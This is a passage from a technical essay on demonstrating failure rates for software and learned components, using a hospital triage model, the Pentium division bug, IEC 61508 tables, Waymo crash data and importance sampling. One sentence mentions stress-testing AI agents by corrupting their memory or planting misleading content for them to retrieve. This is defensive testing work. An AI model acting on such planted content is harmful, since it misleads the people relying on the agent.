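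The hospital model meets the condition if it handles each message separately. A chatbot's replies depend on what came earlier in the conversation, so a tester would have to count each conversation as one trial and would get far fewer trials for the same effort. If the chatbot also keeps notes from one conversation to the next, the conversations are not independent either.

The leap-day example is harder to answer. Littlewood and Strigini call it a textbook mistake, because the tester never sampled the dates on which the program would run. Ladkin adds that if the date affects a program and the tester knows nothing else about it, results from past dates support no conclusion about later ones, and all future service takes place on later dates. To use past results, engineers must either have some reason to think the date does not matter or isolate the part of the program that uses it and check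 that part by analysis. With ordinary software they can often do this by reading the code. Nobody can yet reliably pick out the numbers in a large learned component that respond to dates and check them separately. The vendor could still run the model with simulated future dates, but only if it thought to vary the date.

A program can also depend on inputs that its makers don't know about. Ladkin retells an experiment in which a team jammed satellite navigation signals in the North Sea and took a ship through the area. The ship's radar stopped working. The radar's manufacturer said it did not use satellite navigation, but one small component relied on the timing signals. Ladkin concludes that developers of safety-critical systems must understand exactly what goes into them.

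A learned component can't fully meet that standard. The hospital model might be affected by any feature of a message, such as length, spelling or the signature at the bottom, and the vendor can't list the ones that matter. Drawing test messages at random from real traffic helps a good deal as long as the mix of messages stays the same, because the features that matter then appear in the test in their natural proportions, even if no one has noticed them.

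Daniels and Tudor also object that running a million copies for one hour each is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin replies that a million independent trials give the same evidence however many copies are used. Ladkin is right about programs whose hours of running are independent trials, while Daniels and Tudor are right about programs in which a fault can build up over time. If a fault needs 50 hours of continuous running to build up, no number of one-hour runs will reveal it.

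Finally, the tester has to recognise failures. Ladkin's urn works only if every ball gets the right colour. At the hospitals, someone must read the messages that the model left unmarked to find missed emergencies, and if the readers overlook half of those emergencies, they will estimate half the true rate. A specification can also be wrong. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, its software delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered weight. Daniels and Tudor cite this as a case where the software met its requirements. The delay would have passed a test against those requirements.

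These examples do not rule out a failure rate for software. Most describe tests that broke the method's conditions, and the ones about dates and hidden inputs show that engineers may not know whether they have met those conditions. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, engineers met these conditions well enough to show by statistical testing that the main protection software fails on at most one demand in 1,000. Demands on such a system are rare, perhaps a year apart, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent.

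Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on mathematical proof, backed by testing, and on the practices in DO-178C. They note that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service has been destroyed because software developed to this standard or its predecessor failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a statistical argument presented without statistical analysis. Both sides agree that testing cannot demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that aviation demands, but they draw different conclusions from this.

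### When the same input gives different outputs

A language model usually picks each next word at random, with likelier words picked more often. If the hospital model works this way, it may mark a message as urgent in one run and not in the next. For that message, *f*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. The formula still holds, and a message that the model misses one time in ten adds a tenth as much to the sum as it would if the model always missed it. Ladkin's 2017 chapter similarly treats each possible result of a random step as the start of a separate program with its own chance of running.

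The hospitals cannot tell from the overall rate which kind of failure they have. Suppose one model always misses the same 1% of urgent messages, while another has a 1% chance of missing any urgent message on each run. If the hospitals run every message three times and treat it as urgent when any run marks it, the first model will still miss 1%, but the second will miss one in a million, because all three runs have to go wrong. This takes three times the computing and produces more false alarms. Real models probably fall between the two, and a tester can estimate where by running a sample of messages several times each.

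However, those repeats do not count as extra messages, because a tester who runs one message 230 times learns a lot about that message but almost nothing about the rest of the traffic.

Random outputs also complicate the hospitals' check for a faulty chip, which was to run the message again on another machine. A misreading may now disappear on the second run by chance, even if the first chip is sound. To prevent this, the hospitals would have to make both machines use the same random draws, or turn off the randomness so that the model always picks the most likely word.

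### The Pentium division bug

The best-known design flaw in a chip led to a public dispute about operational profiles. In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed errors in his work on prime numbers. He found that three computers with Intel's new Pentium processor gave a wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while his older computers gave the right one.

The Pentium found a quotient two binary digits at a time, looking up each step in a table with 2,048 entries. If one step was slightly off, the next could correct it, but five entries held a 0 instead of a 2, an error too large to correct. Every Pentium of that design had the flaw. Intel blamed a faulty script for dropping the five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the transistors on the chip and finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. It traces all 16 to a mathematical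 mistake in how Intel defined the table.

Intel and IBM then published very different estimates of how often users would get a wrong answer. Intel's came from a white paper, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994). IBM Research (1994) released its figures on the day IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
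| Numbers that users divide | all bit patterns equally likely | results of simple decimal arithmetic |
| Chance of error per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

A division went wrong only if both numbers had certain patterns. The dangerous divisors included numbers just below 3 or 9, which are very rare among random bit patterns but common in ordinary arithmetic. For example, a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 stores a result very slightly below 3. IBM added and subtracted random amounts in dollars and cents, and found that between one in 2,000 and one in 300 of the results were dangerous divisors. It then assumed that one divisor in 1,000 was dangerous and that one in 100,000 of the numbers being divided would then cause an error, which gives one error in 100 million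 divisions.

The estimates differ by a factor of roughly 400,000. Assumptions about which numbers users divide account for a factor of 90, and assumptions about how often they divide them account for a factor of 4,200. IBM assumed that a spreadsheet user's computer would do nearly 5,000 divisions a second for 15 minutes a day. Gwennap considered this absurd in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a trade-press analysis from that December. When a spreadsheet recalculates, it mostly repeats earlier divisions, and those that were correct the first time will be correct again. Gwennap also pointed out that IBM sold competing processors.

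Intel's assumptions also suited some users poorly. Gwennap estimated that an engineer whose programs did 100 million divisions a day would get a wrong result about every three months, even at Intel's error rate. Most word processors would never be affected, because they don't use that part of the chip. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, calculated error rates ranging from one in 40 billion divisions for perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications, according to Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*.

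Gwennap estimated the Pentium's average time to a physical failure, from causes such as electromigration, at 200 years, which is about 570 FIT. The division bug's failure rate is about 4 FIT on Intel's assumptions and 1.7 million FIT on IBM's. Failures from the bug were therefore either negligible compared with physical failures or about 3,000 times as frequent. Edelman (1997), who analyzed the mathematics of the bug in detail, thought that evaluating the risk to users might well be infeasible.

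Intel gave in a week after IBM's announcement and offered every customer a replacement, at a cost of $475 million. It had run more than a trillion test divisions, and the results matched its estimate of one error in 9 billion for random numbers. But no number of random tests could measure how often people's spreadsheets would divide by a number just below 3.

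## How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate?

If a component runs on n randomly chosen inputs without failing, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. The failure-rate targets for flight-control software are so low that demonstrating them this way would take more than a million years. A computer could run the hospital model on enough inputs for a useful test in hours, but clinicians would need years to judge the answers.

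### The rule of three

A component with failure probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, this chance must be at most 5%. This takes about 3/*p* tests, since e^(−3.0) is about 5%. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6/*p* tests.

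To show with 95% confidence that the model meets the hospital vendor's promise of fewer than one missed emergency per million messages, a tester needs three million messages without a failure, or 30 days of traffic. A plan that allows one failure takes 4.7 million messages, and one that allows two takes 6.3 million. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because repeatedly extending a failed test until it passes will lead to approving too many bad models.

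When a program fails a test and the flaw is repaired, the tester has to start counting failure-free hours again from zero. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had all ten defects fixed. Neither has any known defects at the end, but the second will probably reveal new ones in the next 10,000 hours.

The same arithmetic underlies Annex D of IEC 61508. The standard has four safety integrity levels, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has one range for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that run all the time. Daniels and Tudor reprint the annex's figures for the failure-free experience that each level needs:

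| Level | Failures per demand | Demands needed, 95% | Demands needed, 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours needed, 95% | Hours needed, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
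| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁵ |

The last figure in the SIL 1 row seems to be a slip for 4.6 × 10⁶. As printed, it implies that 99% confidence requires less evidence than 95%, which is impossible. The other figures are 3/*p* for 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* for 99%, where *p* is the lower limit of each range. To show only that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, the upper limit for SIL 4, a tester would need 30,000 demands at 95% confidence instead of 300,000.

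### Ten billion hours

The classic argument that testing cannot reach the strictest targets comes from two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Requirements like this refer to hours, but software fails on inputs, so they first converted one into the other. If a program receives *K* inputs per hour and fails on each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

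P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Ktp*)

A digital flight-control system handles ten or more inputs per second, or at least 360,000 in ten hours. If the permitted probability of failure over those ten hours is one in a billion, the permitted probability per input is at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A program that just meets this target fails once in ten billion hours on average, or once in 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the program meets the target would require running those copies for three times as long without a failure. Few makers of such systems can afford to test more than ten copies.

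Some engineers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability-growth models. Testers run a program until it fails, repair the defect, run it again, and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. They use the curve to predict the failure rate of the latest version without testing that version for long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and on the fitted curve each repair cut it to about a quarter of its previous value. If that continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the remaining defects would by then be so rare that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, finding the last defect would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

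Even these figures rely on the assumption that a curve fitted to a few common defects also holds for defects billions of times rarer. That extrapolation is much longer than the chip maker's factor of 78, and no known physical mechanism supports it. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several separately written programs, because nobody could show that the programs fail independently.

The outlook improves if a component decides rarely and testers can run it quickly. Butler and Finelli kept the same target, assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second, and varied how often the component has to decide in service:

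| Decisions in service | Average test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A component that decides once a day averages less than half a decision every ten hours. It is therefore allowed to fail on about one decision in 420 million. A computer that runs ten tests a second can run that many in 1.3 years.

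Butler and Finelli did not think this would help much with the systems they cared about. An aircraft's controls must make decisions far more often than once a day, and systems that decide less often usually take longer over each decision. They also pointed out that testers must determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

### The cost of judging answers

The hospital model makes more than one decision a second, but its target is far more lenient than an aircraft's. One failure in ten days is about 4.2 million FIT, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. The tests are also fast. Suppose the hospitals would accept a bound of one missed emergency in 100,000 messages. Demonstrating this requires 300,000 messages without a failure, which is three days of traffic. If the model takes a tenth of a second per message, one machine could process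 that many stored messages in little more than eight hours.

Clinicians then have to decide which of those messages were urgent. At a minute each, this takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Checking the vendor's original promise of one in a million would take 50,000 hours. Clinicians can skip the messages the model marked, but if it marks one in ten, this saves only a tenth of the work. To save much more, the tester would have to use tests that are more likely to produce failures.

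Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that some requirements for software were too strict for anyone to demonstrate before the system went into service. By the time they wrote *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the main doubts were now about matters such as whether the test equipment worked properly and whether the oracle, the person or program that judges each output, was right.

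They also clarified that the limit described in their first paper depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it. Other writers had commonly misread the paper as setting a fixed limit, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 per demand. Some requirements were still far beyond the limit for their systems. A new reactor design proposed for Britain called for a protection system that fails on at most one demand in a billion, which was a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

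Testers can sometimes use later events to identify failures. The hospitals could check which patients with unmarked messages needed emergency care in the following days. This would take much less work than reading every message, but it would miss some failures. If a nurse happened to read an unmarked message that afternoon and called the patient in, the records might show no emergency even though the message should have been marked.

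Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a similar difficulty with a safety monitor in a driverless car. If the monitor lets the car carry on, what happens next often shows whether that was right, but if it makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened without braking. Engineers have to simulate that, including how other drivers would have reacted, and the answer depends on their model.

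The test messages must also represent the traffic the claim covers. Three consecutive days in July would contain few messages about flu. The hospitals could instead draw 300,000 messages at random from the 36.5 million they receive in a year, which would take no more of the clinicians' time. A hospital that has not yet taken messages online has no such record, so its tester would have to borrow messages from elsewhere or write them. The bound then depends on how closely those messages resemble the ones the hospital will receive.

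### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results, but engineers usually also know something about a component from its design, earlier checks, or similar products. They can combine this knowledge with the test results using Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, which is how probable they consider each possible failure rate, and then use the results to shift probability towards the rates that explain them best.

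The prior is hard to specify because few experts can honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate. If they choose a convenient distribution instead, they add assumptions they can't justify, and these can determine the answer when a test produces few failures or none. In conservative Bayesian inference, experts state only the one or two beliefs they are prepared to defend, and the method uses the worst-case prior consistent with them.

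Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work through a case. An expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005, and will say nothing more. In the worst prior that fits this statement, there is a 99% chance that the failure probability is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the system fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

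0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

or about one in 95. Nearly all of this comes from the expert's 1% of doubt.

If the system handles 50 demands without a failure, it cannot be one that always fails. The worst case is then a system that fails on about 2% of demands, which has a 36% chance of handling all 50. Bishop and colleagues weigh the two possibilities by how likely each makes this result, and find that the probability of failure on the next demand is at most 0.000573, or about one in 1,750. Without the expert's opinion, 50 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, at 95% confidence.

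The figure depends on both the 50 tests, which made the disastrous cases unlikely, and the expert's 99% confidence. If the expert had been only 90% sure, the same tests would have given a figure of about one in 780. However many successes follow, the figure never drops below 0.0005, because the expert has not said how far below 0.0005 the true value might be.

An expert who sees some chance that the software has no faults can demonstrate a failure rate below the floor, because each further successful test makes it more likely that the software is fault-free. Allowing for that chance can be reasonable for a simple shutdown program. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules it out for driverless cars, on the grounds that nobody can expect software built on machine learning to be free of faults.

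The worst prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. Bishop and colleagues warn that users cannot calculate the chance of surviving thousands of demands by compounding the cautious figure for one, because a different prior is then the worst. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability of future operation without failure.

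*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests basing the expert's 99% mainly on how many similar systems, after similar checks, later turned out to be as good as their makers believed. To calibrate its confidence this way, the vendor would need a record of earlier models that passed comparable tests and were then used for years in hospitals where someone checked for missed emergencies.

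Engineers can also set a less demanding reliability target for the component. Sizewell B's main protection software was originally supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, according to Bishop and colleagues, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. After reviewing the safety of the whole plant, they found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted that figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code, and statistical tests confirmed it after the reactor had its licence. The hospitals could similarly have nurses read every unmarked message by the end of the day, so that a miss would cause a delay of only hours.

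### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the largest public record of a learned component in service. By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using the rule of three, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

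If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. In a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400 years silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe before deciding whether its maker may put it on the road in large numbers, a decision that comes before 100,000 cars are in daily use.

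Strigini added that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence beforehand. Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. Suppose that before any road testing an assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of human drivers'. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% sure that the car's death rate is no higher than human drivers'. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure, and one who starts at 10% needs 476 million. Zhao and colleagues think that high initial confidence could come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can check these by conventional methods.

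Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
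| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These miles are enough to bound the rate of serious crashes. Waymo had about three in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. The upper bound on Waymo's rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

Waymo acknowledges that its miles are not enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and it does not list fatal crashes separately. Its total is now just under Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, so even a record without a single death would not quite show, at 95% confidence, that its cars have a lower death rate than the national rate Kalra and Paddock used.

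The comparison also depends on the human crash rates used. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, had earlier compared crash rates over 56.7 million Waymo miles with human rates. Waymo now weights the human rates by where in each city its cars drive, which makes the two operational profiles more similar. It cannot do the same for time of day, because the data on human mileage don't include it. In another message in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, a participant warns that the human rate varies a great deal with circumstances and that companies have an incentive to choose one that makes their cars look safer.

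*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the overall result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, although its rate in Austin, where it had driven relatively little, was 4% higher than theirs. Waymo's newer figures for Austin, based on 21 million miles and a different measure, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

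All these totals pool many versions of the software. Under Daniels and Tudor's rule, any change to the software restarts the count unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier miles. Waymo answers that studies of other safety technology also pool different products, and that splitting its miles would weaken the statistics. Suppose one version drives five million miles in a week. Human drivers would have about one serious crash over that distance, so a week without one is very weak evidence about the new version. Human drivers would also have about 19 crashes with some injury, compared with three or four at Waymo's average rate. A week of driving could therefore show that a version had become as bad as human drivers at avoiding injury crashes overall, but not that it had become worse only at avoiding the rare serious ones.

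The totals also leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing this incident and another involving Highway Patrol cars, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective changes, but the cars kept entering construction zones.

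The November incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have appeared in the crash figures even if those figures had included freeways. The regulator and the company were counting different kinds of failure. The cars can have a low average crash rate on city streets and still all share a flaw that shows up whenever a freeway lane is closed.

### Near-duplicates and wrong grades

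The rule of three assumes that each test is a separate draw and that someone grades every answer correctly. When either assumption is wrong, the stated bound is usually too low.

Near-identical messages do no harm if the hospitals draw messages at random from a year's traffic, because near-copies then turn up about as often as they will in service. They weaken the test when the tester picks messages in groups. Suppose the tester chooses 30,000 patients and takes ten messages from each. Patients tend to repeat themselves, so a model that handles one of a patient's messages correctly will probably handle the other nine. If all ten always passed or failed together, the 300,000 messages would count as only 30,000 independent tests, and the bound on the failure rate would be one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000. The same problem arises when a vendor enlarges its test by rewording each message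 ten times.

Successive miles of driving are also alike, since they often have the same road, weather and traffic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor doubts that miles are independent. Each failure then increases the driving needed to reach a given confidence, and several failures in a row increase it even more.

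Crash records can also contain duplicates, which push the estimate the other way. IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records before they could calculate any rate. They also discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes, for example because the automation was not switched on or no real crash had happened. They judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police, and a different rule for that judgement would have given a different rate. A single classification can matter when failures are very rare. Waymo has had about three serious crashes, so misclassifying one would change its estimate by about a third.

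Records may also omit the kind of failure. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a car's safety monitor misses two dangers and intervenes needlessly twice in 50,000 decisions. A coarse log might record only that it made four errors. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their analysis assumes that every decision has been graded correctly.

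Clinicians at the hospitals can record a false failure or overlook a real one. If they wrongly call one routine message in 10,000 urgent, they will record about 30 false failures among 300,000 messages, and even a perfect model will fail the test. A second clinician can correct these errors by rechecking the 30 messages, which takes half an hour. Overlooked emergencies take much longer to find, because someone would have to reread all the messages, which would take another 5,000 hours. If the clinicians notice only half of the model's misses, 300,000 messages without a recorded failure support a bound of one in 50,000 on the model's failure rate.

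A second reading also helps only if the second reader notices what the first one missed. If the clinicians grading the model also labelled the messages it learned from, it may have learned to overlook the same unusual descriptions of a heart attack that they do. They would then grade those misses as correct, however many messages they read.

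## Can tests of a learned component be accelerated?

Testers can make a learned component fail more often by giving it difficult inputs, but they cannot infer from the number of failures alone how often it will fail in service. They can estimate that rate if they know how common the difficult inputs are in service. Otherwise they would need a law like the Arrhenius formula, which relates a chip's failure rate to its temperature, and nobody has found one for learned components.

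### Faster, harder and harsher tests

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) examines which reliability engineering methods could work for AI and proposes three ways to accelerate tests. Testers can run the component more often than customers would, feed it harder inputs, or put it in harsher environments than it was trained for. Hong and colleagues doubt that testers could speed up ageing, as chip makers do with heat, because software usually does not age.

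Running the component more often gives a true acceleration factor. If a test car drives 200 miles a day instead of 20, engineers can expect ten times as many failures per day if the roads and weather are comparable. The hospital model could process a day's messages in under three hours, a factor of almost nine, but clinicians would still need 5,000 hours to judge 300,000 messages, so the factor measured in their time is one.

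Harder inputs could save some of that time. One example from Hong and colleagues is testing face recognition on identical twins. Suppose a phone's face lock accepts the wrong twin in 20% of attempts, and one unlocking attempt in 100,000 comes from the owner's twin. Twins then cause two failures per million attempts. The maker can get a good estimate of the 20% from a few hundred pairs of twins, but it needs other data to estimate the one in 100,000. Hong and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the inputs or attacking the component deliberately. For these tests there may be no equivalent of the one-in-100,000 rate, because artificial noise may not match anything a customer's camera produces, and attackers choose how often to attack.

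Testers can estimate how often some harsher conditions will occur in use, but not others. Weather records can show a carmaker how much driving takes place in heavy rain. Testers can also corrupt numbers inside a running model to imitate a faulty chip, and use chip statistics to estimate how often such faults occur. At ByteDance's rate, the hospital model's eight GPUs would have one incident of silent corruption in about 28 years. If testers injected 1,000 comparable faults and 30 of them led to a missed emergency, the hospitals could expect such a miss about once in 900 years. But testers have no records from which to estimate how often the model will receive messages unlike anything in its training data.

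Hong and colleagues left the acceleration factor as the key problem for later work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) keeps the three kinds of acceleration and extends them to AI agents, which are models that use software tools and take actions. Testers might corrupt an agent's memory, make its tools fail or plant misleading content where the agent will retrieve it. Pan and colleagues have a more modest aim for such tests, which is to show how performance degrades and whether safeguards detect and contain the failures. Testers can learn both without knowing the acceleration factor.

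### A classifier under graded noise

One experiment resembles a chip maker's test at several oven temperatures. According to Pan and colleagues, Faddi and others (2025) trained an image classifier on a standard set of small photographs and attacked it at several noise levels. They used two common methods that calculate which small pixel changes will most mislead the classifier. They counted the misclassified images over successive rounds of retraining and fitted reliability-growth curves with extra terms for the noise level, the mix of attacks and the training settings. These terms helped the curves follow the counts. The classifier's accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered.

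Results at high noise levels cannot be extrapolated to normal use in the way that results at high temperatures can. Engineers who tested an electronic device at 40, 60 and 80 °C could extrapolate to 10 °C because they expected the same process to continue there more slowly. The classifier still makes mistakes at its normal noise level of zero, perhaps because a photograph is badly lit or shows an unusual breed of dog. Those mistakes have different causes from the ones the attacks produce, so a curve fitted to the attack results cannot predict how many there will be. The classifier also changed with each round of retraining, as if a chip maker had altered its design between tests at different temperatures. The experiment can show whether retraining makes the classifier more resistant to these attacks, but not how often it will fail on a customer's photographs.

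### Weighting tests by how often their inputs occur

Importance sampling is the closest true counterpart to an accelerated chip test. The tester draws inputs from a distribution that is rich in failures and then weights each result to correct for the difference from service. As before, *p*(*x*) is the share of inputs of kind *x* in service and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the component fails on one. If *q*(*x*) is the share of that kind in the test, then

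P(failure) = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

and the estimate from *n* tests is

(1/*n*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *y*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if test *i* failed and 0 if it passed. An input that is 100 times as common in the test as in service gets a weight of 1/100. The weights come from counting inputs, so the tester does not need to know why the component fails.

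Suppose 1% of the hospitals' messages are ambiguous, such as one that mentions "a funny feeling" in the chest after lunch. The tester collects 3,000 of these, and the model handles all of them correctly. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on at most one ambiguous message in 1,000. Since only one message in 100 is ambiguous, such failures affect at most one message in 100,000 overall. An ordinary random sample would need 300,000 messages to include 3,000 ambiguous ones, so testing only ambiguous messages cuts the clinicians' work from 5,000 hours to 50.

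This bound covers only the ambiguous messages. If the model also fails on one plain message in 10,000, its overall failure rate could be about ten times the bound, and testing more ambiguous messages would not reveal this. To bound the contribution of plain messages at one in 100,000 as well, the tester would need about 297,000 of them, which would eliminate almost all of the saving. The tester also has to know what share of messages are ambiguous. If the share is 3% rather than 1%, the bound is three times as high.

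A mixed test covers both groups, but its estimate can be unstable. Suppose the tester judges 10,000 messages, half of them ambiguous. Each ambiguous message has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each plain one has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. Twenty failures among the ambiguous messages and none among the plain ones give an estimate of 4 failures per 100,000 messages. One failure on a plain message would raise the estimate to about 24.

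Now suppose the model fails on one plain message in 50,000, which makes the true total about 6 per 100,000. The method is right on average, but a tester who runs the test once will usually get an estimate around a third too low, because the 5,000 plain messages will contain no failure about nine times in ten. Most of the other times, the estimate will be about four times the true total.

In the ideal test, every input would cause a failure, and the different kinds of failure would occur in the same proportions as in service. Every input's weight would then equal the true failure rate, so one input would be enough to measure it. But building such a test would require already knowing every failure.

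### Accelerated driving in simulators

Engineers have greatly accelerated tests of driverless cars this way. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves around the car when those moves were most likely to matter. They then weighted the outcomes by how likely ordinary drivers would be to make the same moves. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A factor of 1,000 would reduce the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for to 275,000.

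The accuracy of the weights depends on the model of ordinary drivers, and the test outcomes depend on the simulator. Weighting cannot correct for a danger that the simulator does not reproduce. Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which engineers repeated simulated tests on a real track. Of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, as were 6.7% of the runs that were safe in simulation.

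Testing the parts of a car's software separately can also mislead. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 simulator study in which researchers injected errors into the parts that detect objects and locate the car. Errors in one part triggered errors in others, and statistical models that treated the parts as independent fitted the results less well.

### Estimating outputs as rare as one in a billion

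The hospitals can count messages by broad type, but nobody can state the exact probability of each possible message. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided this problem by using artificial inputs. They used eight methods of generating random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of program code. Each method drew its tokens (words or pieces of words) independently, so the probability of any text was the product of its tokens' probabilities. They tried to estimate how often a small language model would choose a particular next token.

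The researchers ran each of three models on about 4.3 billion texts per recipe to find the true frequencies of output tokens. They then selected 256 tokens per recipe and model, with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could then run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled tokens more often if they pushed the model towards the target output, and the other changed a text one token at a time in a random walk that favoured texts that did the same. A third method, which did not search for failures, recorded the numbers inside the model just before it produced its output, split each record into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent. With 65,000 records, there are more than four billion combinations. Importance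 sampling was the most accurate, and all three methods beat ordinary sampling.

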